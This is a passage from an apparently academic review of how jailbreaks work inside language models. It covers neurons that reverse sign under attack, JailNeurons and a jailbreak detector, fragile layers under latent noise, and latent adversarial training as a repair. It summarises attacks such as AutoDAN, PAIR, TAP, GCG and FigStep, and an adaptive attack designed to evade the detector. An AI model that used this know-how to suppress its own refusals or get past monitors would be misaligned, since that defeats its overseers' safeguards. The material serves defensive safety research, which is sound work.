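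The results of circuit-guided scaling fit that last prediction on at least some models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the edit raised the safety rate from 4% to 93% under AutoDAN, but only from 4% to 20% under PAIR. On Qwen3-4B, however, it raised the rate under PAIR from 48% to 94%. Measuring the sign of the chosen heads' output during each attack would show whether the sign explains the difference.

The effect of scaling depends on the signal already present. This makes scaling more selective than steering, but it also makes it backfire on neurons that support refusal of a plain request but oppose it under attack. Steering avoids this problem because it adds the same amount whatever the sign of the existing signal, but it also adds that amount on harmless prompts. The original Llama-2-7B had an over-refusal rate of 60.1%. Steering strong enough to produce 80.1% refusal under attack raised that rate to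 76.0%, while Steer2Edit reached 88.1% refusal with over-refusal at 66.4%.

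## Weakness as reversal: neurons that change sides under attack

Some neurons push towards refusal on prompts that the model refuses, but towards compliance on jailbreaks that succeed. These neurons are weak in the sense that an attack can turn them against refusal. Amplifying a component backfires if its contribution changes sign in this way under attack.

*NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) looks for these "reversal neurons" in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. NeuroBreak is an interactive system that measures each neuron's contribution, displays the results as diagrams, and lets a security expert compare prompts, switch neurons off and choose which ones to train. The prompts come from SALAD-Bench, a public benchmark with ready-made jailbreaks of five types: human-written templates, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, GCG and TAP. In TAP, as in PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request,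 but TAP explores several rewordings at once.

### Character and behaviour

For each layer, Zhang and colleagues train a linear probe on the model's state at the last token of the prompt. The probe's weights, $w_{\text{toxic}}$, give the layer's harmfulness direction. The probe's accuracy is 76% in the worst early layer, passes 90% after layer 15 and peaks at 93% in layer 28. From the middle layers onwards, successful jailbreaks shift to the harmful side and refused ones to the benign side, although both contain a harmful request. The direction therefore seems to reflect how the model is about to answer at least as much as what the prompt asks for.

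The system then selects feed-forward neurons with the importance score of Wei and colleagues, keeping those that matter for safety but not for general ability. That score ignores whether a neuron supports or opposes refusal. Zhang and colleagues add two measurements that have a sign. A neuron's character is the cosine between its value vector $v_i$ and the harmfulness direction:

$$S_i = \frac{v_i \cdot w_{\text{toxic}}}{\lVert v_i \rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{toxic}} \rVert}.$$

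Character depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. A neuron's behaviour is how far its actual output $a_i$ moves the state along that direction on a given prompt:

$$A_i = a_i \cdot \frac{w_{\text{toxic}}}{\lVert w_{\text{toxic}} \rVert}.$$

Since $a_i = m_i v_i$, where $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, this equals

$$A_i = m_i\,\lVert v_i \rVert\,S_i.$$

An attack doesn't alter the weights, so behaviour can only change sign if the activation does. In older networks that set negative activations to zero, this could not happen. Llama models use a gated activation, which *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) writes as

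$$m = \mathrm{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}.$$

Both inputs depend on the prompt, and $x_{\text{in}}$ can be positive or negative. This allows four combinations.

| Character | Activation | Behaviour | Effect on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful ($S>0$) | positive | $A>0$ | towards harm |
| harmful ($S>0$) | negative | $A<0$ | away from harm |
| benign ($S<0$) | positive | $A<0$ | away from harm |
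| benign ($S<0$) | negative | $A>0$ | towards harm |

For example, suppose a neuron has a benign character of −0.3 and a value vector of length 2. On a prompt that the model refuses, the gate gives 1.5 and the other input is 1.0, so the activation is 1.5 and the behaviour is 1.5 × 2 × (−0.3) = −0.9. On a successful jailbreak, the gate still gives 1.5 but the other input is −0.4, so the activation is −0.6 and the behaviour is +0.36.

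The reliability of these signs depends on the single direction used to compute them. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) found no clear linear boundary between harmful and benign activations, and describes jailbreaks as moving activations out of a closed harmful region. A neuron that helped push a prompt's activations out of that region perpendicular to NeuroBreak's direction could look neutral in NeuroBreak.

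### Switching neurons off

In one case study, an expert examined AutoDAN, the most damaging of the five attacks, which lowered the model's safety score to 0.66 (higher is safer). The system selected 0.34% of the neurons for analysis. Successful and refused AutoDAN prompts diverged sharply at layer 11. There, switching off one group of harm-suppressing neurons moved the model's states towards the harmful side, while switching off the other groups did not.

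The expert then switched neurons off across all layers. Switching off the neurons that suppressed harm lowered the safety score from 0.6 to 0.2, with little loss of general ability. Switching off the neurons that promoted harm also lowered the score, to 0.5, although this should have made the model safer. In an earlier test on the last layer alone, removing the harm-promoting neurons had moved the states further to the benign side.

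The expert's explanation was that some neurons that appear harmful support refusal indirectly. Behaviour measures only what a neuron adds to the state directly, but that addition also affects neurons in later layers. Suppose a neuron in layer 22 adds 0.2 in the harmful direction, which causes a neuron in layer 32 to subtract 0.5. Switching off the layer 22 neuron removes both effects and leaves the final state 0.3 further towards harm. Gradients showed that some harm-promoting neurons in layer 22 strongly affect activations in layer 32.

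A gradient shows influence, but it does not show that this influence caused the drop in safety. The case study also has no comparison with random neurons, so part of the drop could be general disruption. Researchers could test the explanation by switching off the layer 22 neurons while holding the layer 32 neurons at their normal activations. If the explanation is right, most of the drop should disappear. Either way, deleting every neuron that pushes towards harm is not a safe repair.

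### Reversal neurons and over-refusal

Another expert used NeuroBreak to find out why some jailbreaks get through. The expert compared the successful jailbreaks that lay furthest on the harmful side in the last layer with prompts the model had refused. A group of neurons had switched from suppressing harm to promoting it, and similar neurons turned up in other layers. In fine-tuning, the expert gave extra weight to these reversal neurons and to the earlier neurons that most affect them. The model then resisted all five types of attack better, but it also refused substantially more harmless requests on a test of over-refusal.

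Reversal neurons can be benign or harmful in character. Benign-character neurons have positive activation when the model refuses and negative activation during the jailbreak, while harmful-character neurons go from negative to positive. In separate training runs, favouring the benign-character neurons caused more over-refusal than favouring the harmful-character ones. The expert suspected that benign-character neurons keep a general tendency to steer the model towards refusal, even after they have reversed under attack.

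The formula for behaviour doesn't predict this difference by itself, because moving either kind of neuron's output by the same amount has the same direct effect. The difference may depend on which harmless prompts activate the neurons. If training shifts a value vector by 0.3 in the benign direction, the state moves by 0.3 towards refusal on a harmless prompt where the neuron's activation is 1.0, but by only 0.015 where it is 0.05. Benign-character neurons would cause more over-refusal if they are more active on harmless prompts that mention dangerous things. Recording the activations of both kinds of neuron on such prompts would test this.

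It is less certain that reversal causes jailbreaks. The harmfulness direction seems to track the answer the model is about to give, so a last-layer neuron that helps write "Sorry" or "Sure" could change sign because the answer changed. The same problem applies to LED's toxic layers. The expert also compared different prompts, so some neurons may respond to differences in topic. A better test would be to replace the reversal neurons' activations during a jailbreak with their activations on a refused version of the same request, and see whether the model refuses.

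### Template attacks and rewritten requests

The expert also switched off the safety neurons selected for AutoDAN and measured how well the model still resisted other attacks. Resistance to human-written templates and GPTFuzzer dropped much more than resistance to TAP. The model's states also followed similar paths through the layers under AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and the human-written templates, but a different path under TAP. This may be because the other three attacks put a template in front of the original request, whereas TAP rewrites it.

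Refusal under template attacks therefore seems to depend on a shared set of neurons. The test removed these neurons without checking their signs under each attack, so it doesn't prove that all the template attacks succeed by reversing them. Still, the result means that a repair built on template attacks could miss the neurons needed to resist rewritten requests. *HARC* gives another reason to expect this, because it found that PAIR and a role-play template affect a model's harmfulness and refusal signals in opposite ways.

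### The fine-tuning comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the experts' findings lead to a better repair. For each of the five attack types, they used 100 prompts to locate neurons and train the model, and another 100 to evaluate it. The training data paired successful jailbreaks with refusals built from stock phrases and the name of the relevant harm category.

NeuroBreak has two versions. NeuroBreak-Auto trains all the selected safety neurons equally. NeuroBreak-Guided starts from the same neurons but gives more weight to harmful-character reversal neurons and the earlier neurons linked to them. The comparison methods were full fine-tuning, LoRA, and RSN-Tune, the variant of SN-Tune that leaves out neurons needed for general text. RSN-Tune and both versions of NeuroBreak each changed about 0.2% of the model's parameters.

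After one pass over the data, full fine-tuning achieved low attack success rates but lowered the utility score from 0.61 to 0.58. LoRA preserved utility, but TAP still succeeded 16% of the time and GCG 14%. RSN-Tune kept utility at 0.62 but was also weak against the more advanced attacks. Both versions of NeuroBreak gave stronger protection overall at competitive utility. NeuroBreak-Guided did best overall. NeuroBreak-Auto was relatively weak against GCG, especially when harmless-looking or humorous wording masked the request.

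The most useful comparison is between Guided and Auto, because they share their data and candidate neurons. It suggests that favouring reversal neurons helps. But Guided also favours the earlier neurons linked to them, so some of the gain may come from those, and no control gave extra weight to randomly chosen candidates. The expert also chose the guided strategy after seeing how trial versions performed, an advantage the automated methods lacked. With only 100 test prompts, a measured success rate of 16% is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 24%.

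Over seven passes, NeuroBreak-Guided's loss fell faster than NeuroBreak-Auto's, and in several settings faster than full fine-tuning's. This shows that the chosen neurons learn the training refusals quickly, but it is little evidence of how the model will handle new attacks.

A bigger limitation is that every attack type in the evaluation also appears in the training data. Two GPTFuzzer prompts can share a template and differ only in the request inside it, so the held-out prompts may closely resemble the training ones. The tests of LED and SN-Tune were harder in this respect, because their training data contained only plain harmful requests. Training on four attack types and testing on the fifth would be more convincing, particularly if the fifth were TAP. Zhang and colleagues write that the fine-tuning improves robustness against adaptive attacks, but they tested it with ready-made prompts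 rather than prompts optimised against the repaired model.

Choosing neurons by eye also makes the method hard to repeat. A neuron whose behaviour changes from −0.01 to +0.01 has reversed, and so has one that goes from −0.9 to +0.36, but two experts might set different cutoffs. A fixed rule could rank all the neurons that change sign by the size of the change. One of the experts who tried the system suggested that it should recommend layers and neurons automatically, which would also help with larger models. The tuning comparison covers only English prompts and one model with 8 billion parameters.

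### How much a few reversed neurons can explain

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, uses another signed measure. This is an attention head's or feed-forward block's direct contribution to the raw score of a refusal word, minus its contribution to the raw score of an affirmative word. As in *JailbreakLens*, jailbreaks suppressed the components that produce refusal, but a drop from 0.8 to 0.1 and a drop from 0.8 to −0.3 would both count as suppression, and only the second is a reversal. Counting the sign changes in these scores would show how common reversal is. *JailbreakScope* also follows the components through the whole answer, since a model may begin with a refusal and comply later. NeuroBreak measures behaviour only at the last token of the prompt, so it would miss a later reversal.

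*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) supports looking at character and activation together. Yang, Sondej and colleagues independently sorted neurons into the same four combinations, using a toxicity probe. To study how direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a model's text less abusive, they set groups of neurons in the original model to their average activations after training. Changing only the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the training's effect, depending on the model.

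In Mistral-7B, training lowered the toxicity score from 0.507 to 0.191. Changing neurons with a toxic character and a positive activation lowered it only to 0.502. When Yang and colleagues also changed neurons with an anti-toxic character and a negative activation, it fell to 0.307. Those additional neurons would have seemed to need no repair if judged by character alone. The same step had much less effect in Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the score from 0.488 to 0.465.

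Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that a handful of neurons is unlikely to explain the weakness fully. Training shifted activations slightly across all feed-forward neurons, and just over half moved in the less toxic direction. Abusive language is a different problem from jailbreaks, but if refusal works similarly, repairing a small set of reversal neurons would miss most of the change that training could make.

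Not every affected neuron has to recover for safety to improve. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested a defence called SafeHold against fine-tuning on harmful data, a threat that changes the weights. SafeHold trains the model's outputs and selects no neurons. It improved safety in five models, although it raised the activation of only 63% to 77% of the safety-associated neurons that the harmful training had suppressed.

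### JailNeurons in vision-language models

In *From "Sure" to "Sorry"*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) look for "JailNeurons", neurons whose removal would turn a successful jailbreak into a refusal. Unlike a reversal neuron, a JailNeuron doesn't have to support refusal on any other prompt. The models they study accept images as well as text, and they define a neuron as one number in a layer's output.

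To find JailNeurons, Gan and colleagues learn a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron in a layer. The mask changes the layer's output from $o$ to $(1-m)\odot o$, which reduces each number by its own proportion. Training minimises

$$\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(m,x), \text{“Sorry”}\big).$$

The first term keeps the mask small, and the second falls as "Sorry" becomes more probable. Neurons with a mask value above 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the model, count as JailNeurons. At the usual settings, they make up less than 2% of neurons.

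On 500 successful jailbreaks, switching off one layer's JailNeurons raised the probability of "Sorry" from almost zero to about 0.20 in Janus-Pro-7B and to between 0.25 and 0.46 in LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Switching off five times as many random neurons left it at 0.005 or less. Random neurons are a weak control, however, because the JailNeurons come from a mask trained to raise this same probability. Training a mask for an unrelated word would show whether the model is especially close to refusing or whether switching off a few neurons can make any chosen word more likely.

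The study also compared attacks. FigStep puts the harmful text inside an image, JAMLLM optimises small changes to the image's pixels, and JailBreakV is a benchmark with a mixture of attacks. In LLaVA, 48% of the JailNeurons for JAMLLM were also JailNeurons for JailBreakV, far more than expected by chance for such small sets. Almost all of the JailNeurons for FigStep were also JailNeurons for JailBreakV, but JailBreakV includes prompts made with FigStep. Switching off neurons found only with JailBreakV still raised the probability of "Sorry" under JAMLLM to between 0.18 and 0.30. These attacks therefore work through some, but not all, of the same neurons, much as NeuroBreak's experts found for text attacks.

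Gan and colleagues found that fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT-8B to refuse FigStep attacks roughly halved the share of JailNeurons for JailBreakV. Most of the remaining JailNeurons had been JailNeurons before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task hardly changed the share.

Gan and colleagues use JailNeurons to detect attacks without editing the model. Their detector, JDJN, takes these neurons from regularly spaced layers and feeds them to a linear classifier. The table compares JDJN with detectors that use other neurons from LLaVA, with figures in percentages. All the detectors were trained on JailBreakV and one set of ordinary image questions, so their training data did not include JAMLLM or the text prompts.

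| Neurons in the detector | JailBreakV attacks caught | JAMLLM attacks caught | Ordinary text prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailNeurons | 99.7 | 94.2 | 1.9 |
| All neurons | 99.3 | 87.4 | 44.2 |
| Selected by importance score | 99.3 | 89.6 | 57.7 |

Choosing JailNeurons mainly reduces false alarms. The choice of training attacks also matters. A version trained on FigStep caught only 52.4% of JAMLLM attacks. XSTest and OR-Bench test for over-refusal with harmless prompts designed to look harmful, and the main version flagged 17% of these prompts in XSTest and 39% in OR-Bench. Editing the model based on the same signal would probably make it refuse some similar harmless prompts.

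Gan and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which optimised an image to produce a harmful answer while keeping the JailNeurons close to their original activations. JDJN still detected 90.3% of these attempts. The attack may have been weaker than they intended, because they chose the weight on evasion by how much the attack's total loss fell. The evasion penalty starts at zero and can only grow, so this criterion tends to favour a low weight. Optimising directly against the classifier's output would be a harder test.

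## Weakness as sensitivity: layers where a small disturbance undoes refusal

A model can refuse a harmful request by a wide or narrow margin, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. To find out, researchers disturb the model's internal state while it answers and check whether it still refuses. Resilience here means that the model keeps refusing when a layer's state is disturbed. A layer is weak, or fragile, if disturbing it often turns a refusal into compliance. Researchers can look for fragile layers using only plain harmful requests, but they need successful jailbreaks to find reversal neurons.

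Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 12 models in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. They gave each model 100 requests from AdvBench, added random noise to the state of one layer while the model wrote its answer, and repeated this for every layer. A judge model, QwQ-32B, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. The noise is useful mainly as a diagnostic, because someone typing prompts into a chat service can't access the model's internals to add it.

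### Three failure rates

Let $A_i^{(\ell)}$ be 1 if the model answers prompt $i$ unsafely with noise in layer $\ell$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ prompts, the per-layer rate and the peak rate are

$$R(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i^{(\ell)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \max_\ell R(\ell).$$

The any-layer rate is the share of prompts that fail in at least one layer:

$$R_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_\ell A_i^{(\ell)}.$$

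Here is an invented example with five prompts and four layers.

| Prompt | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Fails in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Rate | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 80% |

Layer 16 is the most fragile, with a peak rate of 60%. The any-layer rate is higher because it also counts prompt 3, which fails only in layer 8.

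The peak rate was 41% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 45% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and the any-layer rates were 96% and 89%. The base versions of these models had any-layer rates of 99% and 96%, so noise removed most of the difference that safety training makes on plain requests. Gu and colleagues conclude that safety training changes what a model outputs without making its internal states stable.

The any-layer rate exaggerates this, because a model with 32 layers has 32 chances to fail on each prompt. Judging errors also accumulate across layers, and the judge, QwQ-32B, matched human labels on only 79% of 100 responses. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, independently each time, would give a perfectly stable 32-layer model an any-layer rate of about 80%.

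The peak rate is less inflated but depends on the particular noise. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 42%, 56% and 65% with three random seeds.

The noise vector is also as long as the state it disturbs, because Gu and colleagues rescale it to match the state's mean and standard deviation. The disturbance is small only along individual directions, such as the refusal direction, where a random vector with 4,096 entries typically has about 1/64 of its length. But the sum of the state and the noise is about 1.4 times as long as the original state, and the model rescales it before the next block processes it. This shrinks everything the original state contained by roughly 30%, including any refusal signal. In some fragile layers, noise may therefore harm all of the model's processing. Testing harmless questions with the same noise, layer by layer, would separate these from layers where refusal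 is especially fragile.

### Tracking the original safe answer

A count of unsafe answers doesn't show how close the other answers came to failing. Gu and colleagues therefore also measure how probable the model's original answer remains under noise. If $y$ is the answer the model gave to prompt $x$ without noise, its negative log-likelihood is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

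where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives each token. If noise in a layer sharply raises this number, the refusal depends on a state that is easy to upset.

The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where an attack raises the loss on the correct label. A chat model has no single correct answer, but its response to a harmful request is close to a choice between refusing and complying, so the original refusal can stand in for the label. Tracking the probability of a particular harmful answer instead would require someone to write one for every request, and the result would depend on the wording. Each model produces its own refusal, which makes prompts and models easier to compare.

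The measure can rise without any loss of safety. If noise changes "I can't help with that" to "Sorry, I won't assist", the original wording becomes less probable although the model still refuses. The same happens if the noise makes the model produce garbled text. The likelihood therefore measures how sensitive the answer is to noise, and a judge still has to decide whether the new answer is harmful.

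### Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training

Gu and colleagues built a repair on these measurements, called Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT). They first collected 4,862 cases from eight models in which noise in a known layer had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. They used 60% of the cases for training and 40% for testing. For each training case, LAPT adds new random noise $\delta$ to the layer that failed, while keeping the original safe answer $y$ as the target:

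$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LAPT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,\; h_\ell + \delta).$$

Training lasts only 20 steps. The trained weights are then averaged with the original ones,

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{trained}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}},$$

to limit damage to other abilities. Gu and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within five points of the original. The table shows the results on the test cases, with rates and accuracies in per cent.

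| Model | $\lambda$ | Peak rate, before and after | Most fragile layer, before and after | GSM8K, before and after | CommonsenseQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 0.2 | 33, 20 | 17, 16 | 39, 34 | 36, 31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 60, 28 | 9, 7 | 76, 75 | 72, 68 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 0.3 | 44, 25 | 27, 14 | 65, 62 | 78, 73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 36, 13 | 14, 19 | 91, 87 | 84, 84 |
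| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.2 | 40, 20 | 23, 15 | 41, 50 | 68, 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 35, 30 | 17, 14 | 82, 79 | 78, 78 |

The peak rate fell by more than half in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 60% to 28%, but only from 35% to 30% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Averaging may explain part of this difference, since it kept only a tenth of the change from training in the larger model. The five-point drop is also much smaller than the variation between random seeds in the same model, so it may be chance.

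The most fragile layer changed in all six models. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it moved from layer 9 to layer 7, but no layer now fails more than 28% of the time, so the weakness didn't reappear elsewhere at its old strength. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it moved from layer 17 to layer 14, but this isn't very informative because there was no clear peak before the move. The layers around layer 17 had the same 35% failure rate as layer 17.

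LAPT also reduced unsafe answers to plain requests with no noise. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, the rate for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 62.8% to 15.7%. On AdvBench requests outside the 4,862 cases, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell only from 45.5% to 44.5%. Gu and colleagues report that this model rarely gives unsafe answers without noise, so the 45.5% starting rate is suspiciously high, and the judge or the test settings may have inflated it.

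Some of LAPT's benefit may come from extra training on refusals. As with SN-Tune and SafeTuning, the main results don't control for this, because Gu and colleagues didn't train a model on the same answers without noise, or with noise in sturdier layers.

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the choice of layers. It uses much weaker noise, with about a tenth of the spread of the model's activations. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this noise raised the rate of harmful answers to HarmBench requests from 10.7% to 25.7%. Storing the weights in 4 bits each, a common way to save memory, raised it to 21.0%. Under the strongest noise, the rate was 23.3% according to one judge and 62.7% according to another. They probably disagreed because the noise had also damaged the text.

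Their repair begins with 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then shift or compress the weights of one layer at a time, and rank the layers by how much this raises the loss on safety data. Finally, they refine the most sensitive layers with an optimiser that estimates each update from the loss at randomly shifted weights:

$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v,$$

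where $f$ is the loss, $v$ a random direction and $\beta$ the size of the shift. This favours weights whose neighbours are also safe.

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training. With noise at a tenth of the activations' spread, this training cut the harmful rate from 25.7% to 21.1%, and the refinement cut it further to 19.9%. Refining only the sensitive layers gave a lower harmful rate than refining all layers when both weights and activations were in 4 bits (12.3% against 14.0%), but a higher one when only the weights were in 4 bits (9.0% against 6.7%). The choice of layers had a small and inconsistent effect. Liu and colleagues did not test jailbreak prompts.

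### Training against the worst disturbance

Random noise seldom points in the most damaging direction. Latent adversarial training looks for that direction. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into a part $f$ that produces an internal state and a part $g$ that turns the state into an output, and solve

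$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner step finds the disturbance $\delta_i$, with norm at most $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss on the desired answer $y_i$. The outer step trains the model to give that answer despite the disturbance. Casper and colleagues use the disturbances as substitutes for harmful inputs that nobody has found yet, not to defend against an attacker who can edit internal states.

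Casper and colleagues compared training under the worst disturbance they could find with training under random disturbances of the same length. Using the worst disturbance usually gave a better balance of robustness and ordinary performance, most clearly in image classification. In text classification the advantage was small and inconsistent. Results depended heavily on the chosen layer, and the experiments did not include jailbreaks.

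Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did test them. Their disturbances push the model towards a specific harmful answer, and training then restores the refusal. They disturb layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, chosen for even spacing rather than tested fragility. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in per cent. The last column adds both latent training and a similar method that disturbs the input token vectors. A prefilling attack supplies the beginning of the model's answer, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

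| Test | Original | Refusal training | With adversarial disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Training against disturbances helped with all four attacks, including PAIR, against which refusal training alone had made the model less safe. But the Llama-3 results don't separate the effect of latent training from that of the input disturbances. On Llama-2-7B, the input method without latent training had cut the success rate of GCG to 1.9% and of PAIR to 3.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues also report that disturbances without a specific harmful target did about as well as targeted ones against some attacks and much worse against others.

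When a disturbance targets a specific answer, the model practises resisting only one way of complying at a time. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead learn many disturbances at once, without using harmful answers as targets. They add each disturbance at an early layer and record the average shift it causes at a later layer. The shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the search maximises the sum of its singular values, $\lVert C \rVert_*$. This sum is large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For two shifts of length 1, it is about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. They then train the model to refuse under all the disturbances while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the originals.

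The clearest gain was on CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as code. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its average harmfulness score was 22.3 out of 100 before training, 19.2 after the targeted method and 8.3 after the new one. For GCG, the scores were 29.8, 4.5 and 2.2. Both methods increased over-refusal, which rose on OR-Bench from 10.0% to 38.4% with the targeted method and to 19.5% with the new one. Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost no loss of compliance with harmless requests on Llama-3, but their test set was probably easier.

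Training against one kind of disturbance doesn't ensure stability under another. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction from three versions of Llama-2-7B. With its own direction removed, the version given latent adversarial training refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary chat model and 38.1% for a version trained with disturbances at the input. The first two figures have overlapping confidence intervals, so latent adversarial training may not have made the model worse, but it didn't help. It did help when the removed direction came from another model.

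### Whether stability under noise predicts resistance to jailbreaks

A model can withstand almost all random disturbances and still have a failure very close by. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the relation for a classifier with a straight boundary between its two answers. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each entry causes an error with probability $\mu$, the nearest error lies at distance

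$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In an image with 3,072 entries and $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise has a typical length of 5.54. If it causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is only 0.23 away.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that when a decision boundary is straight, tolerance of random noise exceeds tolerance of the worst disturbance by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, that factor is 64. Suppose the boundary between refusing and complying were straight in such a layer, and a prompt's refusal failed under 35% of random disturbances as long as the layer's state. A well-aimed disturbance of 0.6% of the state's length would then be enough to undo the refusal. If a repair cut the failure rate to 1%, the required length would still be only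 3.6%.

The formula also implies that, with a straight boundary and a fixed level of noise, a lower failure rate always means that the nearest failure is further away. Random noise would then rank layers or models correctly, even though it makes them all look too safe. Ford and colleagues found that image classifiers came close to this relation. Training on noise improved both noise tolerance and the distance to the nearest error. Adversarial training, which uses worst-case disturbances, also improved both, but it increased the distance more and noise tolerance less than noise training did. If refusal behaves similarly, LAPT should give some protection against aimed disturbances, but less than latent adversarial training.

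Jailbreak prompts differ from both kinds of disturbance because they can change internal states greatly, but only in ways that text can produce. Casper and colleagues point out that their method trains on some states that no real input can produce. A layer could therefore be fragile under noise that changes its state in ways no prompt can. It could also be stable under noise but fail when a role-play template changes its state by a large amount.

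Training on disturbances at the input has some theoretical support. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves that, for a simplified model, an upper bound on errors under jailbreak prompts falls as the training disturbances get larger. The result concerns worst-case disturbances, so it doesn't extend to random noise in a middle layer.

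The largest empirical comparison also uses optimised disturbances. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked 65 models trained to forget hazardous biological knowledge. When internal disturbances recovered more of a model's knowledge, prompt attacks tended to recover more too, though the relation was weaker for a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute. They also tested nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. In this group, the success of tampering showed no clear correlation with the success of ordinary prompt attacks, but it did correlate with the success of a private multi-turn attack. Nine models, all derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, are too few to rule a relation in or out.

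Chen and colleagues compared four ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The versions that kept refusals more probable under disturbances, which were again learned, also had lower harmfulness scores under jailbreaks. But Chen and colleagues report that random directions rarely caused jailbreaks before optimisation, which seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' high failure rates with random noise. The strength of the disturbance may explain the difference, since Gu and colleagues use a noise vector as long as the state vector and try it in every layer.

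Internal disturbances can also add to the effect of a prompt. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that complied with 4% of harmful requests normally, 42% when steered towards "self-awareness", and 80% when that steering was combined with simple prompt attacks. Steering and prompts evidently weaken the same refusals in this model. But a steering vector points in a chosen direction, so this isn't evidence about random noise either.

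Gu and colleagues' own figures give the most direct evidence on whether sensitivity to random noise goes with vulnerability to jailbreaks, because they also ran GCG on the six original models that they later repaired. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had the highest peak rate on the test cases, 60%, but the second-lowest GCG success rate, 20%. Across all six models, the correlation between the two rates is about −0.2. For the four larger models, Gu and colleagues also give peak rates on the full set of 100 prompts, and with those the correlation is about 0.6. With so few models, the sign of the correlation depends on which peak rates one uses. They do not report running GCG on the repaired models, a test that would have shown whether lowering the peak rate makes jailbreaks harder.

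## Resilience as refusal spread over many components

A model can also lose its refusals because too few components produce them. If most of the refusal depends on a handful of neurons, disabling them stops the model from refusing, even if each of them works well. Experiments have disabled refusal by removing a very small share of a model's neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2025) estimates that about 5% of neurons matter for safety.

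On this view, a model is vulnerable because its refusal is concentrated in a few components, and it is resilient if it keeps refusing after losing some of them. Several newer methods disable important components during training so the model has to learn to refuse with the others.

### One margin carried by two neurons or by twenty

Suppose at the first word of an answer, some neurons together add 4.0 to the margin of refusal over compliance, and the rest of the model subtracts 1.0. The margin is 3.0 whether two neurons add 2.0 each or twenty add 0.2 each. The table shows how the margin changes, ignoring indirect effects.

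| Change to the model's computation | Two neurons | Twenty neurons |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | 3.0 |
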